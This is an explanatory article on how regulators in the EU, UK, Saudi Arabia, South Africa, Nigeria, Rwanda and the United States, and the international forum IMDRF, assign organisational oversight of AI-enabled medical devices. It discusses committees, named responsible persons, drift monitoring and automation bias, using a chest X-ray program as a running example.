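# Oversight committees and named responsible persons for AI in medical devices

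## Medical AI, its makers and what human oversight means

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that meets the legal definition of a medical device and uses artificial intelligence, usually machine learning, for all or part of its medical purpose. These devices look for tumours in scans, predict which patients will need a hospital bed and help work out insulin doses. The familiar safeguard is a clinician who checks the output before acting on it, but regulators and health bodies increasingly expect more from the organisations behind the product. Some want a multidisciplinary committee, a standing group of clinical, technical, regulatory and other members that reviews the system and advises or decides on it. Others want a named responsible person, someone the organisation appoints by name to answer for compliance or safety. A few want both, and some ask for neither.

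### When software becomes a medical device

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer's claims on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation determine that purpose. Of two programs with much the same code, one can therefore be a medical device and the other not. British guidance makes a similar distinction for software that listens to consultations. A product that only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review is not a device, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

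The running example here is a program that examines chest X-rays and flags suspicious ones so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Its manufacturer sells it for finding disease, so it is a device. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the forum where national device regulators work out common approaches, defines a model as the mathematical construct that turns new data into a prediction, and says that a device incorporates one or more models. In the X-ray program, the model produces a score. The device also includes the threshold above which a score raises a flag, the connection to the hospital's image archive, the screen and the instructions. A mistake in any of these can delay a diagnosis.

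The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76 per cent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

### What machine learning adds

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning a training algorithm derives them from examples. The accuracy of the X-ray program therefore depends on how closely new patients and images resemble those in the training set. As they become less similar, the program's performance falls. This decline is called drift, and it occurs, in IMDRF's words, "even though the model(s) have not changed".

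*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sorts changes in data into three categories. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, as when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images have a different contrast. Label shift is a change in how common the disease is. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and the right answer. For example, radiologists may adopt a new definition of a nodule that needs follow-up.

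Label shift alone can greatly change how often a program's flags are correct. Suppose the X-ray program flags 90 per cent of films from people with the disease and, wrongly, 10 per cent of films from people without it. In a chest clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, half of the flags are correct. If the same program screens a population where one person in fifty has it, only about one flag in six is correct.

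Averages can also hide a decline. If the program gets worse only on films of bedridden patients, and these are a small share of the total, the overall figure barely changes even though the sickest patients get the worst results.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, used a model with 48 input features to predict hospital admissions among chronic patients and decide whom nurses should follow up first. The developers trained the model on 2018 data, tested it on 2019 data and monitored its inputs after release. In mid-2023 the monitor detected drift in one input, the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which describes the case, adds that a shift in a more influential feature could have altered the risk scores. The case is good evidence that a monitor can detect such a change, but it doesn't show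 that the change harmed anyone.

Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model on newer data, which produces a new version that somebody has to check before it reaches patients. Device law is poorly suited to this. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in 2025, concluded that existing approaches suit products that are more static and easier to judge at a single moment, as HTN reported. Predetermined change control plans, under which a regulator approves specified changes in advance, partly address the problem. The Commission wants continuous monitoring in real use, and staged authorisations under which a new model first works under close supervision, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

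### Who makes, uses and checks the device

The manufacturer is the company legally answerable for the device. It designs the product, or has another firm design it, and markets it under its own name. The EU's AI Act calls it the "provider". The deployer is the hospital, clinic or other body that uses the system under its own authority. In the running example, a software company is the manufacturer and the hospital whose radiologists see the flags is the deployer.

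A regulator such as the MHRA or the FDA enforces the law. An independent assessor examines the manufacturer's evidence before sale. In the EU, the assessors are notified bodies, organisations that the authorities designate to audit and certify manufacturers. In the United States, the FDA mostly reviews the evidence itself. Some products reach the market without any such assessment. The Commission found that manufacturers had declared many AI products in the UK to be Class I, the lowest risk class, which requires little more than registration.

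One organisation can hold two of these roles. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that their team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had released 17 algorithms into its own radiology practice since 2019. A hospital that builds its own X-ray program has no outside supplier to complain to. A hospital that makes a device and uses it only in-house is exempt from most of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, provided that, among other conditions, it works under an appropriate quality management system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

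A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented procedures a company uses to design, make, check and correct its products. For the X-ray program, it would specify, for instance, who may change the training data, how the company tracks which version each hospital runs, and how a radiologist's complaint reaches an engineer. Committees and named persons, where a manufacturer has them, usually work through these procedures.

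Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's duty to collect and act on evidence about a device once it is in use. The similar term "market surveillance" refers to the checks that public authorities carry out on products and companies.

Manufacturers have the legal duty of post-market surveillance, but hospitals hold most of the evidence. IMDRF acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on the sites that use a device for much of the data they need to track its performance. Neither side has been thorough so far. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1 per cent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous detection of drift. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a count by Dolin and colleagues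 in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after release.

### Three levels of human oversight

People use the phrase "human oversight" for very different activities. In the IMDRF draft, it ranges from labelling training images to watching for failures years later. It helps to separate three levels.

Human oversight of medical AI operates at three levels. A radiologist oversees a single output by looking at a flagged film and agreeing with the system or overruling it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about people in this position. The manufacturer or hospital controls the system over its whole life, deciding whether to release or buy it, where to set the threshold, who watches for drift and when to switch it off. A state regulator supervises the organisation and can demand evidence, order corrections or take a product off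 the market. The subject here is organisational oversight, because committees and named responsible persons work at that level.

One reason not to leave the matter to the radiologist is that drift is a change in a rate, which nobody can see in a single film. A radiologist who overrules three flags in a morning cannot tell whether that is bad luck or the first sign of a fault.

Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored films at two NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England. Their monitoring system tracked the images going in, the findings coming out and the readers' responses. It raised an alarm about the findings if the odds of a positive result appeared to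 have doubled or halved, after allowing for the patients' age and sex. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the software's output on 18 films in each of ten sessions over three months. The software's outputs stayed mostly stable, but the readers at one site accepted them more and more often.

Luis and colleagues take this as a sign of growing automation bias. That is plausible, but the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the readers may have been learning when the software was right. The last author also runs Newton's Tree, the company whose platform did the monitoring. The study's missing data may be more telling. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the data from one trust after that deadline, so they could report on inputs and outputs at only one of the two trusts. Careful reading of X-rays would not have prevented this loss;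 someone had to be responsible for extracting the data on time.

In some designs, nobody checks individual outputs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that signs off normal films without a radiologist. Hospitals ordinarily catch reading errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, which they can't do when there is no human report. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the films that the software called normal. An organisation has to decide how large the sample should be, who pays for the reading time and what error rate should end the arrangement.

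Human oversight also raises a question of fairness. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a "human in the loop" can become superficial governance, with a person nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the Commission worried about clinicians becoming a "liability sink", blamed for risks they could not realistically manage.

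### Committees and named persons

Moving responsibility up to the organisation does not settle who inside it should act. Two options are a committee and a named person, which have nearly opposite strengths.

The case for a committee is that no single person knows enough. If flags from the X-ray program jump by a third in a week, a radiologist can tell whether patients are sicker, an imaging engineer whether someone changed the scanner settings, a data scientist whether the jump exceeds chance, and a quality manager whether the law requires a report. Together they may find the cause in an hour. But a committee that meets monthly won't see a fault that starts the day after a meeting until the next one, and when eight people share a decision, each can reasonably believe that another will follow it up. A committee can therefore further blur responsibility that is already unclear. In Our Health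 Partnership's *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025), a clinician on the Commission asked whether the developer, the deployer or the doctor is responsible when a system adapts.

Naming a responsible person makes it clear whose job oversight is. European device law requires every manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. Inspectors know whom to question, and that person knows to expect it. But one individual may lack the expertise to judge a drift report or the time to read it, and an employee may hesitate to halt a product on which the employer's revenue depends. A named person without the power to act is another liability sink at a higher level, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

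An oversight committee can work together with a named responsible person, with the committee advising and the person required to decide. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends a similar role to the named person's for radiology, in which monitoring has an owner and "stop rules" set in advance when to withdraw a model. Such rules help because the owner does not have to find the courage to set that threshold when a problem arises.

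### Six questions for each case

Rules that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in force. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Who must appoint? A duty on the manufacturer does nothing by itself about a hospital that sets the threshold badly.
2. What qualifications must the person or the members have? A rule may specify a degree, years of experience or professional registration, or merely ask for "appropriate" expertise. For a committee the question is also which disciplines must be present.
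3. What powers come with the role? Advising, approving and stopping are far apart. The power to stop the X-ray program means being able to switch off its flags on a Friday evening without first persuading the sales director.
4. How independent is the role? This depends on who pays the person or the members, who can dismiss them, and whether they report to the people whose deadline is at stake.
5. Who is liable if something goes wrong? An appointment may leave liability with the company, or it may expose the individual to penalties.
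6. Does the rule bind? A statute, a guideline and a proposal can use identical words. The UK government has accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but acceptance is a statement of policy, and a manufacturer cannot break a recommendation until someone turns it into a rule.

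## National guidance for AI device makers: Saudi Arabia, South Africa and others

The medical device regulators of Saudi Arabia and South Africa have each written guidance for manufacturers of AI-enabled devices. Both require manufacturers to run a quality management system, assess risks, monitor the device in use and report changes, but leave them mostly free to decide who does the work. Neither regulator asks for a multidisciplinary committee or a qualified person responsible for AI compliance.

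There is a reasonable case for leaving this open. A start-up with nine employees cannot fill a standing committee with clinicians, engineers and lawyers, and a large manufacturer may already have several such committees under other names. But doing so makes lapses harder to investigate. If nobody at the maker of the X-ray program looked at the monitoring data for two months, an inspector must first work out whose job it was.

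Both regulators rely on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical device companies. It requires top management to appoint a manager, called the management representative, to make sure the company documents its quality processes and to report on how well they work. The standard does not require the representative to know about AI, and makers of devices without AI, such as surgical gloves, must appoint one too.

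### The legal force of the Saudi guidance

The Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA) issued guidance early, with version 1.0 of its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (MDS-G010) dating from November 2022. It applies to software that diagnoses, manages or predicts disease by analysing medical data. A manufacturer needs marketing authorisation to sell the X-ray program in Saudi Arabia, and the guidance explains what the application must contain.

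SFDA's website now lists the document under a new title, *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), with the same date, 3 January 2023, that appears in the code on each page of version 1.0. The new title may mean that SFDA has edited the text since. If so, it did not count the edit among its main changes. Two presentations by SFDA officials on the authority's new and updated guidance, Al Dalaan's *Regulatory Updates* (2025) and Alghuraibi's *Regulatory Updates* (2026), list no revision of the AI document.

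MDS-G010 is probably not binding by itself, because it belongs to the lowest of four tiers of Saudi rules and has no penalties of its own. Al Dalaan shows the Medical Devices Law, which does carry penalties, at the top, followed by a regulation, then twelve numbered sets of requirements, and finally standards and guidance documents. But SFDA also uses the guidance to repeat rules from higher tiers, and those keep whatever force they had. One of them requires a manufacturer to tell SFDA about a significant change to a device within ten days, and about a lesser change within thirty. A company that replaces the X-ray program's model without telling SFDA therefore breaks a formal requirement. Including a data scientist on the risk team is only advice, which SFDA took from an American guide to applying the international risk standard to machine learning.

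SFDA's wording blurs the difference between advice and binding rules. MDS-G010 calls itself "this Regulation" at one point, and SFDA's *Guidance on Digital Health Products* (2025), numbered MDS-G027, refers to "additional regulatory requirements" for AI devices. Even advice has some weight, because SFDA also grants the authorisation. A manufacturer that departs from the advice has to persuade SFDA officials that its own way is as safe.

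### Competent staff and a risk team

SFDA asks that the people assigned to AI projects be competent in their jobs. The team should know technology and software engineering and understand how clinicians will use the product. SFDA doesn't specify a degree, minimum experience or professional register, so a team of two engineers who had spent some weeks in a radiology department could argue that it complied.

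SFDA can be much more exact about software. It gives example bands, not a rule, for performance measures on a scale from 0 to 1. A score below 0.6 is unsuitable, one from 0.61 to 0.8 calls for revision, and one above 0.81 is good enough for the product to go on to clinical validation. On the figures used earlier, the X-ray program scores 0.9 both for detecting disease and for leaving healthy films unflagged, but only 0.5 for the share of its flags that are correct in the chest clinic. SFDA lists all three measures, and 0.5 falls in the unsuitable band. Someone at the manufacturer has to decide which measure matters for a program that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads films, and defend that choice, but SFDA doesn't specify who.

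In MDS-G010, the risk management team comes closest to a multidisciplinary committee. SFDA expects the team to be cross-functional and to include data scientists, because a machine learning model will make errors and the people who handle those errors need training. The risk plan must assign responsibilities, set criteria for acceptable risk, define what triggers an update and provide a way to return to an earlier version. If nobody can estimate how often a failure will happen, which SFDA considers common in machine learning, the team should judge the risk by its severity alone. The team for the X-ray program therefore cannot dismiss a missed tumour as rare without data on how often it happens. The risk work must be reviewed before the product goes on sale.

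This is sound practice, but it falls well short of a committee. SFDA specifies no members other than data scientists, and it doesn't require a chair, a minimum number of clinicians or a schedule of meetings. It also gives the team no power to stop a release. The plan must cover information that arrives after launch, but the manufacturer may assign that work to other people.

SFDA goes further on independence, at least in one place. For certain devices, depending on their risk, someone who played no significant part in developing the device and has nothing to gain from it should check the results of the clinical evaluation. Read literally, that excludes most employees, whose salaries depend on sales, and implies an outside expert. But SFDA softens the condition with the phrase "where possible or as far as possible". The reviewer's only task is to judge whether the evidence supports the intended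 use, and that work may end long before a hospital replaces its scanner and the program starts to drift.

A manufacturer may also have an authorised representative in Saudi Arabia, with a written mandate to deal with SFDA on its behalf. This gives officials a local contact, but the definition allows the representative to be a company rather than an individual, and it doesn't mention expertise in AI or any other field.

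SFDA can check much of this on site. Alghuraibi lists updated guidance on how the authority inspects quality management systems, including the rights and duties of its inspectors. At the maker of the X-ray program, an inspector could ask for the history of every version, since under MDS-G010 the company should keep records good enough to restore an old one. The inspector could also ask how the company defines a significant change, and who last decided that a change was not significant. The quality system must include a procedure for classifying changes, but it doesn't have to reserve the decision for any particular person, so the engineer who wrote an update may also classify it as minor.

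### Handing control back to a person

SFDA also considers when software should stop and a person should take over. For autonomous systems, it writes, "there might be a need for a hand-off strategy". The X-ray program in its basic form hardly needs one, because a radiologist reads every film. A version that signed off normal films without a radiologist would need a strategy for detecting blurred images, or patients unlike any in its training data, and passing those films to a human reader.

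The manufacturer can program the software to send certain films to a human reader, but someone at the hospital has to decide who receives them, how quickly that person must look at them and what happens overnight when no radiologist is on duty. The SFDA guidance does not cover these decisions. It groups human oversight with the software features that interact directly with the user, which makes oversight mainly a matter of design that the manufacturer can settle before the sale. It also asks manufacturers to review the screen design so that it does not unduly influence the user.

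SFDA's rules on evidence may do more to protect the radiologist's judgement. It wants studies to compare clinicians using the device with clinicians working without it, and it considers testing clinicians against the device alone to be the wrong approach. Comparing clinicians with and without the device can expose automation bias before the device goes on sale, because it would show whether radiologists miss more tumours with the device's help, however accurate the device is on its own. SFDA also wants manufacturers to validate locally any device developed and approved abroad.

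SFDA's digital health guidance of August 2025, MDS-G027, lists human oversight as one of six areas of concern for AI devices. It expects a defined role for clinicians who use the device and safeguards that let a person check its output and intervene. This is firmer than saying that a hand-off strategy "might" be necessary, but it still concerns the clinician using the device and does not create a post at the manufacturer or the hospital.

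Saudi hospitals seem to have named people responsible for device safety in general. In a summary of adverse events and complaints for 2025, Alghuraibi counts 1,554 officers at healthcare providers. SFDA received 183,644 reports that year, of which manufacturers and other companies sent 125,662, healthcare providers 57,696 and the public 286. These totals cover every kind of device, so they can't be used to assess reporting on AI in particular. Such a system also might not catch drift. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but there is no visible sign when AI software fails to flag a tumour on an X-ray. The missed tumour may come to light a year later in another department.

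### South Africa regulates the company first

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) started from a weaker legal position. It had not yet begun to register individual medical devices when it issued *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* in September 2025. It licenses companies instead. Anyone who wants to make or import the X-ray program needs an establishment licence under the Medicines and Related Substances Act of 1965, and lists the program in the application.

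SAHPRA does not use the company licence to require a committee or a named person for AI, although the licence would be a natural place for such a requirement. Its communication on AI adds no role to any that the general licensing rules require of a company's officers.

The communication combines existing duties with expectations. A manufacturer, whether or not its devices use AI, must hold the licence, meet the general safety principles for all devices and report incidents. SAHPRA adds guiding principles on matters such as transparency and monitoring, and it acknowledges that formal pathways for AI devices do not exist yet. Under these principles, manufacturers should establish safeguards, "such as human oversight or fallback mechanisms", especially where the clinical risk is high. A company could follow this wording with a fallback that involves no person, such as a program that shuts itself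 off when image quality drops.

SAHPRA asks for more on the quality management system. It wants evidence that the manufacturer complies with ISO 13485, including software design controls and a process for handling complaints. Where applicable, the system should also cover the governance of data and model training. This could easily include a committee that approves training data, but the manufacturer decides whether to have one.

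For riskier devices, SAHPRA relies partly on other countries' regulators. A device in either of the two highest risk classes needs prior approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by the World Health Organization. This can indirectly bring in a named person. If the X-ray program has European approval, European law requires its manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person's duties come from the European rules, however, and a manufacturer with approval from elsewhere may have nobody in the role.

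### Monitoring and changes in South Africa

SAHPRA gives more concrete guidance than SFDA on what manufacturers should do after a device is sold. They should check that its performance in the field matches what they promised, and SAHPRA suggests three ways to do this: compare a periodic sample of cases with the correct answers, follow what happens to patients, and count the cases in which a clinician was worried by the software's suggestion and did not follow it. If performance differs significantly from what was expected, the manufacturer should find the cause and correct it, perhaps by retraining the model.

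The sampling takes careful judgement. Suppose the maker of the X-ray program checks 200 films a month from a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease. About 20 films in the sample will show disease, and a program that catches 90 per cent of them will miss two on average. If its detection rate falls to 80 per cent, it will miss four on average. But a program that hasn't changed will also miss four or more in about 13 per cent of months. An alarm set at four misses would therefore go off once or twice a year even if the program had not got worse, and an alarm set much higher would let a real decline continue. SAHPRA sets no sample size or threshold and does not say who should choose them.

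Counting the suggestions that clinicians reject has a different weakness, because a falling count can mean either that the software has improved or that clinicians are reading less attentively. The rising acceptance that Luis and colleagues observed is ambiguous in the same way. Manufacturers will be tempted to favour the first explanation because they have a product to sell, which is a good reason to have someone independent review the figures. SAHPRA does not ask for such a review.

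A manufacturer should notify SAHPRA before making a significant change, such as a new use or a different core logic. It may fix minor bugs under its own quality system. SAHPRA advises companies to lock the version of the algorithm at the time of licensing and update it only through a controlled process, and it expects a change control plan from those that foresee updates. This guidance depends on somebody in the company recognising that a change is significant. An engineer might regard retraining the X-ray program on newer films as routine maintenance, while a radiologist might think it creates a new product.

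SAHPRA also makes the hardest judgements itself. It explains that large language models fit device law poorly because they can give different answers to the same question and their developers rarely disclose the training data. A manufacturer that cannot meet a standard requirement for such a product should ask SAHPRA whether the best available information will do. Once a product is on sale, SAHPRA may inspect companies, demand corrections and, in severe cases, suspend or revoke the authorisation. Its Medical Device Committee, which reviewed the communication before publication, advises the regulator and has no part in a manufacturer's daily decisions.

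### What South African clinicians have to answer for

In December 2025, the Health Professions Council of South Africa published ethical guidelines on AI for practitioners (Booklet 20). Under these guidelines, AI may support a practitioner's judgement but never replace it, and the practitioner remains fully accountable for the decision. The council has authority only over the health professionals it registers, so it cannot discipline a software company, in South Africa or abroad.

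Section 71 of South Africa's privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or other substantial effects on a person. If a radiologist accepts hundreds of results in a shift with barely a glance, the software has effectively made the decisions, even though a radiologist was present. Booklet 20 contains no clear test for distinguishing this from real oversight. A workable test would be whether the clinician could understand the output, had the skill to question it and recorded how it affected the decision.

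When the council consulted on a draft in early 2025, a group of doctors, scientists and lawyers also asked for a definition of automated decisions that matched section 71 and a clear route for complaints and disputes. The council published the final version without a second round of comment.

This leaves responsibility uneven. A patient whose tumour the device failed to flag can find out which radiologist read the film and complain to the council. SAHPRA's communication does not provide for an equivalent named person at the manufacturer, where someone chose the threshold that caused the device to miss it. The UK commission's concern that clinicians could become a "liability sink" applies fairly strongly here.

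### Rwanda and Nigeria

Rwanda's regulator issued guidelines for AI-based medical software in December 2025. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) adopts ethical principles from the World Health Organization, including transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. The principle of human oversight is general enough that a manufacturer could satisfy it with a committee, a named officer or a radiologist who reads every film.

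Nigeria has rules for medical software in general. The *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024), issued by the country's food and drug agency, NAFDAC, prohibit making, importing, advertising, selling or using a medical device without registration. Ahanwa (2026), in *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria*, finds no requirement in the Nigerian rules for algorithmic transparency or for assessing algorithms for bias. Ahanwa, who lectures in law at Nnamdi Azikiwe University, wants regulations specific to AI, compulsory validation before sale, stronger surveillance afterwards and an AI Medical Device Advisory Committee.

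A committee with that title would most likely advise the agency rather than sit inside a manufacturer. It could tell officials whether the patients in a company's validation data resemble Nigerian patients, which would help a regulator with few AI specialists of its own. It would be of little use if the number of X-rays the program flags suddenly rose, because the people who can find the cause work for the manufacturer and the hospital.

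## International practice principles and United States device rules

In Saudi Arabia and South Africa, the regulator asks for competent people but lets the manufacturer decide how to organise them. A working group of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), chaired by an FDA official and an MHRA official, has written an international version of this approach. IMDRF's page *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* lists the other participants, who come from regulators and health ministries, including SFDA and SAHPRA, and from device companies such as Siemens Healthineers, Medtronic and Lunit, but not from hospitals. The United States follows the group's principles, and its own quality rules also require the management representative specified in ISO 13485.

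### Ten principles and no committee

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (N88, 2025) is a three-page list of ten principles. Under the first, the manufacturer understands what the device is for, and "multi-disciplinary expertise is leveraged throughout the total product life cycle", which runs from the first plans until the device leaves the market. IMDRF reasons that people from several disciplines know the setting in which the device will work, help to define its purpose, and make it safer and more effective.

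IMDRF does not list the disciplines or say how many people should take part, and it gives them no vote. A radiologist could contribute expertise by spending one afternoon with the developers of the X-ray program or by having to approve every release. The word "throughout" suggests more than an afternoon at the start, which could hardly cover a scanner change two years after launch, but it sets no minimum level of involvement.

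Several of the other principles are difficult to follow without people from more than one discipline. The fourth is to keep training data independent of test data. A statistician would notice that two films of the same patient, one in each set, break that independence and make the results look better than they should. The fifth concerns the reference standard, the answer that counts as correct in training and testing. For the X-ray program this could be a radiologist's opinion, a later CT scan or a biopsy, and it takes a clinician to judge how far to trust each. The seventh is to test how the human and the AI work together, including whether users rely on the device too much. The second includes design processes that record decisions and the reasons for them, which gives an inspector something to review, though the principle does not specify who should decide.

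N88 is not binding, and each regulator decides what to do with it. IMDRF calls the principles "a call to action" for standards organisations, regulators and other collaborative bodies. In a progress report of 1 September 2026, IMDRF (2026) lists nine of 14 regulators as having implemented N88, including those of the United States, the EU, the UK, China and Japan. The other five, including Saudi Arabia's, report partial or no implementation.

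That score is weak evidence of organisational oversight. Regulators grade themselves, and "implemented" means that they follow all the relevant elements of a document. The first principle is also broad enough to fit different laws. The EU and the United States both count as full implementers, although EU law requires every device manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance and US law does not.

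### Who takes part at each step

IMDRF might have filled in the detail in its draft life-cycle framework of April 2026 (N93). The draft covers eight steps in the life of an AI-enabled device, from planning to "sunsetting", IMDRF's term for the controlled end of support and distribution.

On quality management, IMDRF mostly refers manufacturers to ISO 13485 and adds guidance specific to AI. The company's quality system should capture how clinicians or patients will interpret the output, trace which training data and model version went into the product, and allow a rapid response when performance falls. IMDRF describes these tasks as processes and does not specify who in the company should carry them out.

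IMDRF's account of human oversight mentions clinicians, other healthcare providers, patients and lay users, but not managers or quality staff. The people it mentions mostly contribute knowledge. Clinicians help choose the features a model uses, label the data, look for bias and check that the results make clinical sense. The design should also let users override or interrupt the device.

This seems too narrow given the risks IMDRF itself lists, which include verification fatigue, when people tire of checking outputs, and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance. IMDRF warns that such risks may develop over time and go undetected in testing. A radiologist whose skills are fading will have trouble noticing it, so someone has to look at the radiologists as a group.

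The table lists whom IMDRF mentions at each step and a decision that the step requires. IMDRF leaves each of these decisions to the manufacturer without suggesting who should make it.

| Step | People who take part | Decision without a named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | A team with several disciplines; users, who help define needs | Whether AI suits the task better than fixed rules |
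| Data collection and management | Domain experts and data scientists, who clean the data; data stewards | When to retire a dataset |
| Model building and tuning | Developers, with clinicians advising on features | How much explainability to give up for performance |
| Verification and validation | Testers who try to break the model; representative users | Whether the measured performance is good enough |
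| Deployment | Staff and clinicians at the site, after training | Whether a site can move from a trial period to routine use |
| Operations and monitoring | The manufacturer, with data from the sites | Whether an alert calls for action |
| Real-world performance evaluation | Clinicians and other users, through interviews and surveys | Whether to retrain the model, change the labelling or do neither |
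| Sunsetting | Internal teams, users and sites, whom the manufacturer informs | When to end support |

The "designated data stewards" in the second row come closest to a named role. They help apply the company's rules on how long to keep data and when to dispose of it. This is useful because an investigator may need the data years later, but a steward has no part in deciding whether the device is safe to sell.

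The decision in the fourth row matters most to patients. IMDRF suggests weighing how serious the disease is, whether later checks in the workflow would catch an error, and how directly the output leads to treatment. For the X-ray program, a radiologist still reads every film, so a missed flag usually means a delay. The same miss rate would be far worse in software that signed off films without a radiologist. IMDRF also says manufacturers may benefit from writing down a clear justification. An inspector could read the justification, but a product manager under pressure to meet a launch date could have written it.

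In one of IMDRF's examples, clinicians keep overriding a device they don't trust, while technical monitoring indicates that the model is working as expected. IMDRF advises the manufacturer to investigate. The example is also a fairly good argument for a standing group, although IMDRF does not draw that conclusion. Neither the engineers nor the clinicians can explain the conflict alone, and if they never meet, the company may not learn that it exists.

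IMDRF comes closest to rules for stopping a device when it discusses models that adapt or act by themselves. Although these are the most dangerous class of product in the document, the wording is weak: manufacturers "may also consider defining governance procedures" for when performance leaves an acceptable range.

N93 was still a draft on 1 September 2026, when IMDRF's list of final technical documents did not include it. The forum's management committee had agreed at its March meeting in Singapore to put the document out for consultation (IMDRF, 2026). Comments closed on 10 June, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*. IMDRF's calendar listed the committee's next meeting for 14 to 18 September. Final approval would have a limited effect on the document's standing, because IMDRF describes N93 as neither regulation nor guidance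 and says it does not imply any convergence of national rules.

### What American quality rules ask of management

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation is binding law. Since February 2026 it has taken most of its content from ISO 13485, so a manufacturer that sells the X-ray program in the United States must now follow that international standard. The regulation does not apply to the hospitals that use the program, some of which have set up their own AI committees.

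Under the standard, top management remains responsible for quality even when it delegates the work. Senior managers must provide the resources, define and document who is responsible for what, and review the whole quality system at planned intervals. They appoint a management representative, who must be a member of management. The representative looks after the quality documents, reports on the system, and promotes awareness of the regulatory requirements among staff, and may have other jobs.

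The competence rule requires everyone whose work affects product quality to be competent by education, training, skills and experience. The company must determine what competence each job needs, provide training where employees fall short, check that the training worked and keep records. An FDA inspector could therefore ask what qualified the data scientist who set the X-ray program's threshold. But the company defines the qualifications, so the inspector mostly compares the employee with the company's own job description.

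The management representative needs no knowledge of AI and has no specific power over releases. The role therefore differs from that of an AI compliance officer, a title that suggests somebody who knows how models fail, reviews each new version against the rules and can refuse to release it. No FDA rule creates such an officer. Suppose complaints about missed tumours double after a hospital replaces its scanner. The representative should make sure that a complaints procedure exists and tell top management if it isn't working. Other people determine whether the scanner caused the misses and whether a retrained model would fix them, and the regulation leaves the company to choose those people.

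The post is still useful because one identifiable manager reports to the board on the quality system, and those reports leave a record. The FDA's previous quality rule exempted records of management reviews and internal audits from routine inspection. The new regulation dropped that exemption, so an inspector can now find out whether anyone told senior managers about the complaints and how those managers responded.

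The rules are still weak on drift. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), an article on an American food and drug law blog, Lenz explains that design changes oblige a manufacturer to verify a device again after release. But a model can get worse while its design stays the same. ISO 13485 requires companies to collect feedback after sale, which may reveal the decline, but only if the manufacturer is looking for it. Lenz, writing about generative AI, thinks the regulation itself may need an update.

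### The draft guidance of January 2025

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled device software and what a manufacturer should include in an application to sell the device. The recommendations concern the product and its evidence: how the model works, where the data came from, how the manufacturer tested the device and what the user sees on the screen.

The FDA's draft deals with organisation mainly through monitoring. It says that a company relying on monitoring to control a risk should describe how it will collect and analyse performance data, deploy updates and corrections, and tell users what it finds. A company would find it hard to describe this well without deciding who does each task, but the FDA does not ask for a multidisciplinary committee or the name of a person accountable for the model. The draft imposed no duties when the FDA released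 it for comment. A final version would also consist of recommendations, which a manufacturer need not follow if it can comply with the law in another way.

### Generative AI and the questions the FDA is asking

Generative AI makes a company's internal arrangements more important. A version of the X-ray program that wrote a draft report instead of producing a score could word the same finding differently each time. The FDA has acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the traditional method of testing a representative sample, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

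Medical devices that use generative AI are rare so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, but this may be slightly out of date or a matter of definition, because the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as using a conversational model as the front end to a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision.

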